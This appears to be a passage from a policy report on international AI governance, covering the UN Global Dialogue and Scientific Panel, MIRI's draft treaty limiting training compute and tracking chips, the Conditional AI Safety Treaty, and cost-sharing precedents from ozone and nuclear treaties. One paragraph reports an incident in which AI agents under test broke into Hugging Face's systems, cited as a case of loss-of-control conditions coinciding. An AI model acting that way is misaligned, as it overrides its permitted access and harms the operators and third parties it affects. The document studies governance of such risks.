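According to EJIL: Talk!, the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", and these cover most of what a treaty would have to settle.

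IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! similarly found that access to technology was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. If a convention's first protocol reflected what most governments want, it would probably concern access. That would reverse the CIGI proposal's order of urgency, though negotiators might agree to one protocol in exchange for the other.

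Child protection is another possible starting point. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the themes in the co-chairs' summary, and António Guterres used the meeting to call for a pledge on child safety. A protocol on child protection would have a good chance of wide support and would show that the process can produce results, but it would do little about loss of control.

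The Panel has worked faster. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a fuller one is due in 2027. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that, according to the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, the preliminary report included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss, but the report may leave out early warnings on which scientists still disagree.

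In September the Panel also issued a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the conclusion that three conditions for loss of control had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems are safe. Governments negotiating a safety protocol could use this kind of quick, independent assessment, even though it falls short of the eventual agreement on the causes of ozone depletion.

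### Whether either body could host a treaty process

The Panel could serve as scientific adviser to a conference of the parties, much as expert assessments have guided decisions on ozone. It must already present its findings at every Dialogue. It could not host negotiations, because its role is explicitly non-political.

The Dialogue has the membership for a universal convention but no mandate to negotiate one. It next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a set of United Nations commitments on technology. The common understandings might supply the aims of a framework convention, but they would not be a treaty. Guterres has said that the Dialogue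 concerns civilian AI, so a convention that grew out of it might omit military uses.

The General Assembly could provide the missing mandate. In December 1990 it set up a committee to negotiate the climate convention, and governments adopted the text less than 17 months later. An AI committee could in principle work as quickly, at least on an equally general text. But Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among all 193 members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She has also argued that groups of countries can act before a global framework exists.

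Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a more modest plan from the Geneva meeting, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines. The plan would need no treaty and might strengthen the position of countries without leading AI companies, but Chatham House doubts it could counter the dominance of the United States and China. If a smaller group did negotiate specific duties first, other countries could use the Dialogue to examine those duties and press for changes before deciding whether to join.

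## Draft treaties that set detailed limits on AI development

Governments that wanted to write specific duties for advanced AI could build on several existing draft treaties that include numerical limits. MIRI's draft of November 2025 is the most developed and would stop frontier training altogether. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would allow frontier training unless government testers found the risk unacceptable. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an earlier text in 2023, with a limit on training compute a thousand times lower than MIRI's. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

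### The case for detail

Article I of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bars each party from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Inspectors couldn't enforce this ban by testing models, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and there is no safe way to test for that. Under Article II, the parties therefore assume that anyone who trains a model above the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to establish how large the training run was.

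Numerical limits also prevent some arguments about wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This settled the maximum size of a test, though the two countries could still disagree about how to measure an explosion.

Treaties also need detail because people move to whatever is left unrestricted. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them for decades. A treaty that limited only the size of AI training runs would leave similar gaps. A company could keep improving an existing model, find a method that needs less compute, or spread the work over many small groups of chips. Most of the draft's fifteen articles are meant to close gaps like these.

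### Training limits, and what they mean in chips

Article IV lets anyone train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and larger runs are illegal. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people have already downloaded some of them. Governments can't prevent the use of these copies, but they could stop anyone from substantially improving them.

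MIRI converts these limits into hardware by assuming that Nvidia H100 chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, an assumption it calls realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A thousand would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days, and 100,000 in under three hours. The draft requires monitoring for clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, a threshold MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A smaller cluster could reach the range that needs approval in about a week, but it would take years to reach the banned level.

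Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about six days. The company must first give its code and an estimate of the compute to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and let the agency's staff examine its data under supervision. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then visit the data centre and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either country can refuse or demand changes. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Under Article XIII, the agency can also test the finished model, partly to check whether the limits are still low enough.

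The agency can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. But the draft doesn't list the grounds on which an inspector may refuse a run. The French company would have no obvious way to contest a refusal by a government whose companies compete with it.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Article V gives each party 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared facility. The party must submit a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips still count until the agency certifies their destruction. Owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building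 and use it remotely.

An appendix to the draft sets a more gradual timetable, based on how quickly a cluster of each size could break the ban. Ten thousand chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so the government would register clusters of that size on the first day. Clusters of 1,000 chips, which would need almost 12 days, have a deadline of day 10, and clusters of 100, which would need 117 days, have a deadline of day 100. Clusters of 16 would have until the second year. This timetable is hard to reconcile with the article's 120-day deadline for everything, but it is probably more realistic, since MIRI expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

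Large sites are much easier to find. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of these chips needs as much power as a small city. Satellites can see the buildings, the waste heat and the transmission lines. To find smaller clusters, governments would use sales records, compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, interviews with technicians, and undercover police work.

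Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. The agency would track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a stock, leave the treaty and quickly train a superintelligence.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips are doing, since people would still be allowed to run old models on them. Article VII allows cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow cables between them would make training impractical. If the agency can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner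 must switch them off. MIRI expects that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop, so at first the system would rely on inspectors on site.

### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms would weaken the training limits each year, by a factor of three according to an estimate that MIRI's authors cite. At that rate, a monitoring limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's authors think would be wrong even if it were possible.

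Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

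To enforce this, Article IX requires each country to set up or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. The United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI's researchers think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies.

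The ban's scope is also unclear. It covers training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute required, but the draft defines neither word. A better way to clean training data might qualify, depending on who was judging. The approved list of methods would help with larger runs, but it doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP, and researchers often try out new ideas at a small scale. An engineer could test a forbidden algorithm on a few chips for several days without giving inspectors a reason to visit.

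The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but believe the training limits would fail without it. They would have the agency answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundary of restricted research over time. Their main precedent is American nuclear weapons law, under which certain information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. They also expect that most researchers want legal jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would stop a good deal of research without police enforcement.

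That is plausible for large research programmes, but much less so for a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, who the paper acknowledges would be difficult to detect. The nuclear precedent also has a weakness. American courts have never settled whether the secrecy rule violates free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works.

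### Who may change the limits and order inspections

As the Executive Council's first members, the United States and China can each veto the agency's changes to the limits. In an emergency, the agency's director can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the treaty itself, and amendments take effect when its members agree, without ratification by the other parties. Those parties can make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

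An earlier version shared power much more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a council of 15 that would make most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected. All parties to the treaty would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. If the agency did not respond within 30 days to a request to train a model, the developer could usually go ahead. The November draft drops much of this to give the two leading countries control over an agreement that can't work without them.

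That control creates a problem with inspections. Under Article X, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, and the country must open the site within 24 hours. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI's draft models the clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The earlier version of the AI treaty let a simple majority approve an inspection.

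The November draft has other ways to detect violations. The United States and China would each keep using satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious. The treaty would cancel any contract that forbids an employee to report a violation, and other countries would offer informants asylum. Under Article XI, a country that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then demand more monitoring or call for sanctions, but this too requires consensus.

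As a last resort, Article XII lets a party sabotage or bomb a facility that is working towards superintelligence. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other parties agree not to treat a proportionate one as aggression. MIRI says it made this explicit because deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. The threat might be credible against a small country, but between the United States and China it would mean attacking a nuclear power, even if the treaty didn't count that as aggression. Article XV raises the same problem by letting a party leave with a year's notice.

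### A staged start

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In its scenario, the United States and China first declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, including a first cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and start tracking chips at home. They then set up secure lines between officials, tell each other each year about their most important AI systems, and give notice before very large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only in the third stage, and the treaty follows in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then eventually building superintelligence.

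The first two stages would amount to a minimal agreement between two countries, so the main uncertainty, as with a framework convention, is whether early promises would lead to stricter ones. MIRI offers the scenario as a possible path, not a recommendation. The notes to the earlier version advised against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. Delay also makes the later stages more difficult, because each year there are more chips to find and governments have had more time to build secret data centres.

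### The conditional treaty and the compute cap

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would require less at first. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would set and revise a threshold for training compute, so the treaty itself has no fixed limit. Developers above the threshold would have to let the institutes examine their models in depth at agreed points during training. If the institutes were not convinced the risk was acceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management procedures, and cloud companies would have to know their customers and report how much compute they used. Unlike the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

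This design depends on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes might have to pause almost every advanced model if they demanded firm proof of safety, and might pause none if they accepted the tests available today. The treaty's text leaves that choice of standard open, so the treaty could turn out to be very demanding or very light.

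The institutes would also have to trust each other. An institute may be unable to get deep access to another country's models, so China might have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American company's model, and the United States might have to do the same with a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model.

Miotti and Wasil's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* would have left less to judgement by capping training at 10²¹ FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions, a single H100 could reach that cap in about 12 days. GPT-3, released in 2020, used roughly 300 times as much compute. The parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. In a separate paper the same year, Miotti and Wasil proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

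| | MIRI draft (2025) | Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Compute-cap treaty (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Training above 10²² FLOP, or holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Training above a threshold that safety institutes set | Training above 10²¹ FLOP |
| What happens then | Approval needed up to 10²⁴ FLOP, a ban above that | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A ban |
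| Who checks | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Safety institutes and private auditors, perhaps with an international inspectorate | A new international organisation |
| Who may change the limit | The technical body proposes, and the United States or China can veto | Safety institutes | The parties, at least once a year |

### Whether compute is a good enough measure

The drafters disagree about how much compute makes AI development dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Critics add that the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, which could stop holding.

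Scholefield and colleagues accept this and call compute thresholds necessary but imperfect. The alternatives are worse in practice because nobody has a standard measure of training data quality, parameter count mostly rises with compute anyway, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. MIRI's researchers would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they want to prevent dangerous models from being built, and testing a finished model would come too late. To deal with the uncertainty, they would set the compute limit low and keep adjusting it.

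By their own figures, the limit could need adjusting within about a year. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because it was slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer could have matched that model with 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2026, just within the limit. They expected some progress of this kind before any treaty took effect and meant the limit to leave a margin. However, they judged 10²⁴ safe for the algorithms of 2025, so negotiators who copied the number today would adopt a weaker treaty than the one originally designed.

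Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time when it runs, which training limits don't count. MIRI's draft lets people go on running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. The draft depends heavily on this judgement, which is probably out of date. Even at the slow end of the United Nations panel's estimate, the complexity of the tasks AI can perform grew fourfold between August 2025 and October 2026. MIRI warns that if models become able to do much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as how they train them, which would require far more intrusive monitoring.

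### Secrets

A training run can involve trade secrets, medical records or classified data, and foreign officials would see all of it under MIRI's draft. MIRI proposes several safeguards. Staff would read the data on site or through a secure system that logs what they open, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visitors. A country could veto individual inspectors and would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

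These rules protect a company against a careless or dishonest inspector, but offer little protection against the American and Chinese governments. Article X requires the agency to pass everything it receives to both, unfiltered. For a Korean or French company, those are the home governments of its strongest competitors. In the earlier version, the agency would have kept information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation. The change makes sense if the United States and China will trust only their own analysts, but it gives everyone else a good reason to hesitate.

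Scholefield and colleagues limit the problem by giving the most sensitive tests to public institutes, whose staff can hold security clearances, and leaving checks on procedures to private auditors, who need to see less.

Some people also worry that a state could turn these powers, which include tracking researchers and centralising computers, on its own citizens. MIRI acknowledges this danger but argues that it is smaller than the danger of a private company building a superintelligence controlled by between one and ten people.

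### Enforcement at home

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three colleagues, relies on politically independent national regulators to make laboratories obey a treaty. That is a poor fit for China, where regulators work under ministries led by the Communist Party and tend to enforce AI rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow the party's priorities.

Local officials in China may resist a treaty even when Beijing sincerely intends to comply. After China adopted a plan against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to warn it before an inspection. Companies can also evade rules without officials' help. The retailer Pinduoduo put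 malicious code in its shopping app to collect users' data, and nobody inside the company had the power to stop it. An AI laboratory might train several parts of a model, each below the treaty's limit, pass an audit, and combine them later.

MIRI's draft deals with much of this by not relying on domestic regulators alone. It would put foreign inspectors in data centres and use sales records to show who had bought chips, and it assumes throughout that a government might help its companies to cheat. The conditional treaty is more vulnerable because it leaves enforcement to each state, although Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections.

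China's civil nuclear industry offers some encouragement. Its regulators aren't independent either, but they are competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors, and by most accounts the arrangement works well. AI negotiators could ask China for competent regulators who work with international inspectors, instead of independent regulators, which its political system doesn't produce. They would need to ask the United States for something similar, since American states compete for data centres too.

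### Whether the leading states would agree

MIRI's authors concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept their treaty, and that it would end the United States' lead in AI. Neither country could stop AI development alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up with them within a couple of years.

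They reply that political will can appear quickly, such as after a near miss or a surge of public concern, and that governments will then need a text ready to use. They also argue that leaders who took even a 10% chance of human extinction seriously would accept the costs. But leaders may never be persuaded that the risk is that high. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, think people may react only to actual harm, so they want companies to be required to report AI incidents now.

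A sceptical government would probably find the conditional treaty easier to accept, because it would have to stop its companies only if the tests went badly. But it would still have to agree in advance that a bad test result could halt its most valuable project. Leaders who doubt the danger can sign such a treaty believing the condition will never be met, and may discover how much they disagree with other signatories about the danger only when the first test goes badly.

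### Treaty-following AI

Some legal scholars propose a different way to make detailed promises credible. States would deploy "treaty-following AI", agents built to obey a particular treaty even when their own government told them to break it. If MIRI's limits were in force and an official asked such an agent to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the agent would refuse. A government would then find it harder to cheat in secret, because its own AI agents would not help it do so.

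The proposal depends on developers being able to make an agent reliably obey a text, even against its operators' wishes. MIRI doubts that anyone can yet give an AI system a chosen goal that reliably, and its treaty is meant to allow time to learn how. Making an agent follow a treaty is a related problem, though it may be easier because the agent would not have to be a superintelligence.

Other states would also need proof that the agent in use is the one they examined, and that nobody has since retrained it or removed the restriction. Getting that proof might require much the same access to data centres that makes ordinary inspection contentious.

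The wording of the treaty would matter even more than it does now. An agent can apply a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP fairly mechanically, though it could still miss a violation if officials split one large run between several agents without telling any of them about the others. It would have much more trouble with a ban on research that "significantly" improves AI. If two governments disagreed about what "significantly" meant, each might build an agent that followed its own reading, unless they had first given a court or another body the power to decide.

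Finally, the agents must be doing work that a cheating government can't easily give to human engineers or an unrestricted model. Their refusal would seriously hinder a forbidden project only once governments and companies depended on such agents to build advanced AI and had no unrestricted ones in reserve.

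## How compliance costs fall on states of different capacity

A treaty like MIRI's would end the United States' lead in one of its most valuable industries. Fiji would only have to pass a law and send in a report now and then, but it might find it harder to hire someone who could write them. Governments would face four main kinds of cost:

1. Administration covers laws, registers, reports and meetings, and above all the lawyers and engineers who know enough about AI to handle them.
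2. Testing and monitoring covers evaluating models, visiting data centres and tracking chips.
3. Forgone development is the value of the models that companies don't train, the chips they don't sell and the data centres they don't build.
4. Exposure to inspection is the risk that foreign inspectors learn commercial or military secrets.

The table gives a rough judgement of how these costs would fall under a treaty that limits training and controls chips. Some countries belong to several groups.

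| Group | Administration | Testing and monitoring | Forgone development | Exposure to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts of frontier developers, such as the United States and China | Small for their size | High, but developers can pay much of it | Very high | Very high: model weights, training methods, military projects |
| Suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Moderate: licences and sales records | Moderate: tracking chips from the factory | High if the treaty limits sales | High: manufacturing secrets |
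| Hosts of large data centres, such as Malaysia | Moderate, with scarce staff | High for their size | Moderate: lost investment | High, though many of the secrets belong to foreign customers |
| States with none of these | Large for their size | Very low, unless every state must test models | Almost none directly | Almost none |

The last group is by far the largest. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites United Nations figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centres.

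A treaty could cost chip-supplying countries a lot of revenue, mainly to restrain other countries' companies. If a country sells $50 billion of AI chips a year and a treaty cuts those sales by a fifth, it would lose $10 billion a year, 200 times the cost of a $50 million inspection agency. It would have a reasonable claim to compensation.

### A fixed duty in a small and a large economy

Suppose a treaty requires every party to run a testing agency that costs $50 million a year. That is 0.05% of a $100 billion economy but only about 0.0002% of a $30 trillion one, so the burden is 300 times heavier for the smaller country. If its government collects 15% of the economy in taxes, the agency would cost one dollar of every 300 in tax revenue.

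The budgets of AI safety institutes have varied widely. Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute in 2023. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. That year Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, although the United States had most of the companies worth testing. An institute with Canada's budget would cost a country with a $100 billion economy about 0.007% of GDP a year, which many governments could afford.

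Staff may be a bigger problem than money. If an agency needs 30 specialists and the country has 100, it has to hire almost a third of them, and foreign companies can pay far more. Camelli and de Mooij observe that many states have no infrastructure for testing AI safety, so they would have no experienced team to build on.

Drafters can avoid most of this cost by applying the duty only where a particular activity takes place. If only models above a high compute threshold need testing, a country where nobody trains such models has nothing to test. It would still need to pass a law and file an occasional report. If these cost $200,000 a year, the country with the $100 billion economy would pay 0.0002% of its income, about the same share as the country with the $30 trillion economy pays for its whole agency.

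### Indirect costs

A training limit could raise costs even in states with no frontier developers, because governments would probably enforce it by controlling chips, which affects everyone who buys them. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,000 each, a university with $5 million could buy 160. If a cap on production raised the price by a quarter, the university could buy only 128, and it would have to register them and accept monitoring.

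Limits could also reduce the supply of open models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked governments to promote open-source AI because it can be adapted to local languages and avoids dependence on one company's technology. A treaty could restrict open models without mentioning them, for example by requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a system. Developers could not then publish the system's weights, and a health ministry that had planned to adapt a free model would have to rent one from abroad. But the country's hospitals would also be safer if criminals could not download the most capable models.

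The largest indirect burden might be a lasting gap with the leading countries. Under MIRI's draft, those countries would keep the models they had already trained above the limit, and latecomers could never lawfully train models to match them.

A freeze on training compute would hurt a country that was catching up with the leader and help one that was falling behind. Suppose a leader has 10 units of training compute and a follower has 1. If the leader's compute doubles every year and the follower's every 18 months, the leader will have 80 units after three years and the follower 4, so the gap will have grown from tenfold to twentyfold. A freeze would keep it at tenfold. But a follower whose compute was growing faster than the leader's would lose its chance to catch up. India might hope to grow that fast, but a Pacific island state could not. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan,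 2026) similarly divides developing countries into several groups with different AI capabilities, which is more useful for negotiators than treating them all as poor.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental treaties have long dealt with unequal costs through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, every party must help protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead because they caused more of the problem and have more money and technology to address it.

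Several proposals would apply this principle to AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, would assign duties according to a country's development, technical capacity and ability to govern AI. It argues that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens without real influence over the rules. *Regulating AI Across Borders*, by the Pakistani legal scholars Ullah and Sohail, calls for a binding treaty with tiered obligations.

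The case for lighter duties for poor countries is strong where duties are expensive to administer. A few companies in two countries create most of the frontier risk, so it would make little sense to require Malawi to pay for an AI safety institute like Britain's. Lighter duties would also make it easier for poor countries to join, and they could gain experience with the agreement before companies started building large data centres there.

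The main objection to giving poorer countries exemptions or later deadlines is that an AI system that could help terrorists make a virus is equally dangerous wherever it is trained. Exemptions could also attract dangerous projects, since a company could rent computers in the country with the latest deadline. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore want their safety protocol to apply to every country eventually, even if only a core group adopts it at first.

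Differentiated obligations can also become outdated. The 1992 climate convention sorted countries into lists, and China was still classed as a developing country after it became the largest emitter. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate protocol that set new limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones. A list based on national income would be even more of a problem for AI, because China still describes itself as a developing country and has some of the most capable models in the world.

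These arguments mostly concern different duties. Negotiators could apply a ban on dangerous training to everyone from the first day, while giving poorer states extra time and money to set up agencies and train inspectors. Nuclear safeguards already work somewhat like this. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol" with the IAEA, which suspends most inspection procedures but leaves the ban on nuclear weapons in force. Saudi Arabia exposed a weakness in this arrangement by keeping its protocol while building its first research reactor. An AI version should end automatically when a country begins to host a large cluster of chips, before anyone switches the cluster on.

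A poor country with a large foreign-owned data centre is the hardest case, because it can't safely be given a long delay before it must comply. It could charge the owner for inspections. If the site cost $10 billion to build, an inspection agency with a budget of $50 million a year would cost the owner 0.5% of the construction cost annually. All parties to the agreement would need to charge similar fees, or owners would build where fees were lowest.

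### Extra time and money under the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty set a common goal but different deadlines. Its *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, gave a developing country ten more years to meet the limits if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person. For a country of 50 million people, that threshold was 15,000 tonnes a year, weighted by how much each chemical harmed the ozone layer. The country had time to change its factories, but it could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay, which kept it from becoming a large new source of ozone damage.

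Article 5 also linked developing countries' obligations to assistance from richer countries. If a government had taken "all practicable steps" but could not comply because money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the secretariat. The other parties then had to meet to consider the matter, and could not start the non-compliance procedure against that government before the meeting.

Later rules divide developing countries further. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. Most developing countries had to freeze HFC use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) reports that India, which is in a later group, must freeze its use in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047.

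The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which richer parties set up in 1991. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports totals to 2025 of $5.14 billion pledged, $4.49 billion approved for projects and $3.90 billion paid out. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, including training for customs officers and technicians, and had completed 86% of them.

Developing countries phased out CFCs, although scientists later traced renewed emissions of one CFC to eastern China. The Fund was only part of the reason, because manufacturers in the rich countries that supplied much of the world's equipment were also abandoning CFCs. Still, *Climate action whose time is here*, in The New Indian Express, plausibly argues that the duties became credible because countries had the means to fulfil them.

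Countries that used small amounts of the chemicals received $350 million, about 8% of the total approved, so most of the money did not go to the poorest countries. This made sense because the fund was meant to remove chemicals. A similar AI fund would spend most of its money where there are chips to monitor, which would disappoint governments that hoped it would build their AI industries.

The rich countries kept their promise fairly well for three decades, but it now looks less secure. The parties adopted a record budget of $965 million for 2024–26. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that about $429 million of this came from earlier contributions and other sources. New contributions were about $526 million. For 2027–29, the treaty's experts estimated a need of $1.2–1.7 billion, according to an Ozone Secretariat meeting report. In November 2026 the parties agreed on only $695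 million, including $360 million of new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. That is 41–58% of the estimated need, and new contributions fell by almost a third.

*An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that the United States had argued that the Multilateral Fund's previous budget was too high and that the Fund would probably approve little more than half of it. The Fund's *2025* (2025) partly supports this, reporting approvals of $138 million that year against an average annual budget of $322 million. But slow spending doesn't prove that countries need less money. Governments may take years to prepare a project, and they still have to meet the same deadlines.

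A ten-year delay could work for some AI duties, such as setting up a national testing agency, but it would make no sense for a limit on dangerous training, because the systems might be obsolete long before the limit applied.

### Peaceful access in exchange for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered states without nuclear weapons access to technology rather than extra time to comply. These states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear technology peacefully, with help from other parties, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

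Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their commitment not to acquire them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Other governments gave up weapons programmes or never started one, though alliances and cost also influenced their decisions.

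The promise of access has been kept only in part. The IAEA helps countries use radiation to treat cancer, breed crops and control insects, but much of this help depends on voluntary contributions. The countries that make reactors and fuel still decide who may buy them. They tightened their rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the same suppliers let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty, so it gained much of the promised access without accepting the treaty's limits on weapons.

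The nuclear powers' promise to disarm has the weakest record. The five powers have far fewer warheads in total than in the 1980s, but all of them still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. States without nuclear weapons complain about this at almost every review of the treaty.

An AI version of the nuclear bargain would promise countries access to advanced models if they agreed not to build dangerous ones. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could provide this access, partly to encourage states to join, but they warn that the models' potential for harm might limit what the body could share. This problem is greater for models than for reactors, because a government that wants a bomb must still extract plutonium from its reactor's fuel, while someone with the weights of a powerful model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. The leading states would probably offer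 access through their own servers, and could then cut it off during a dispute.

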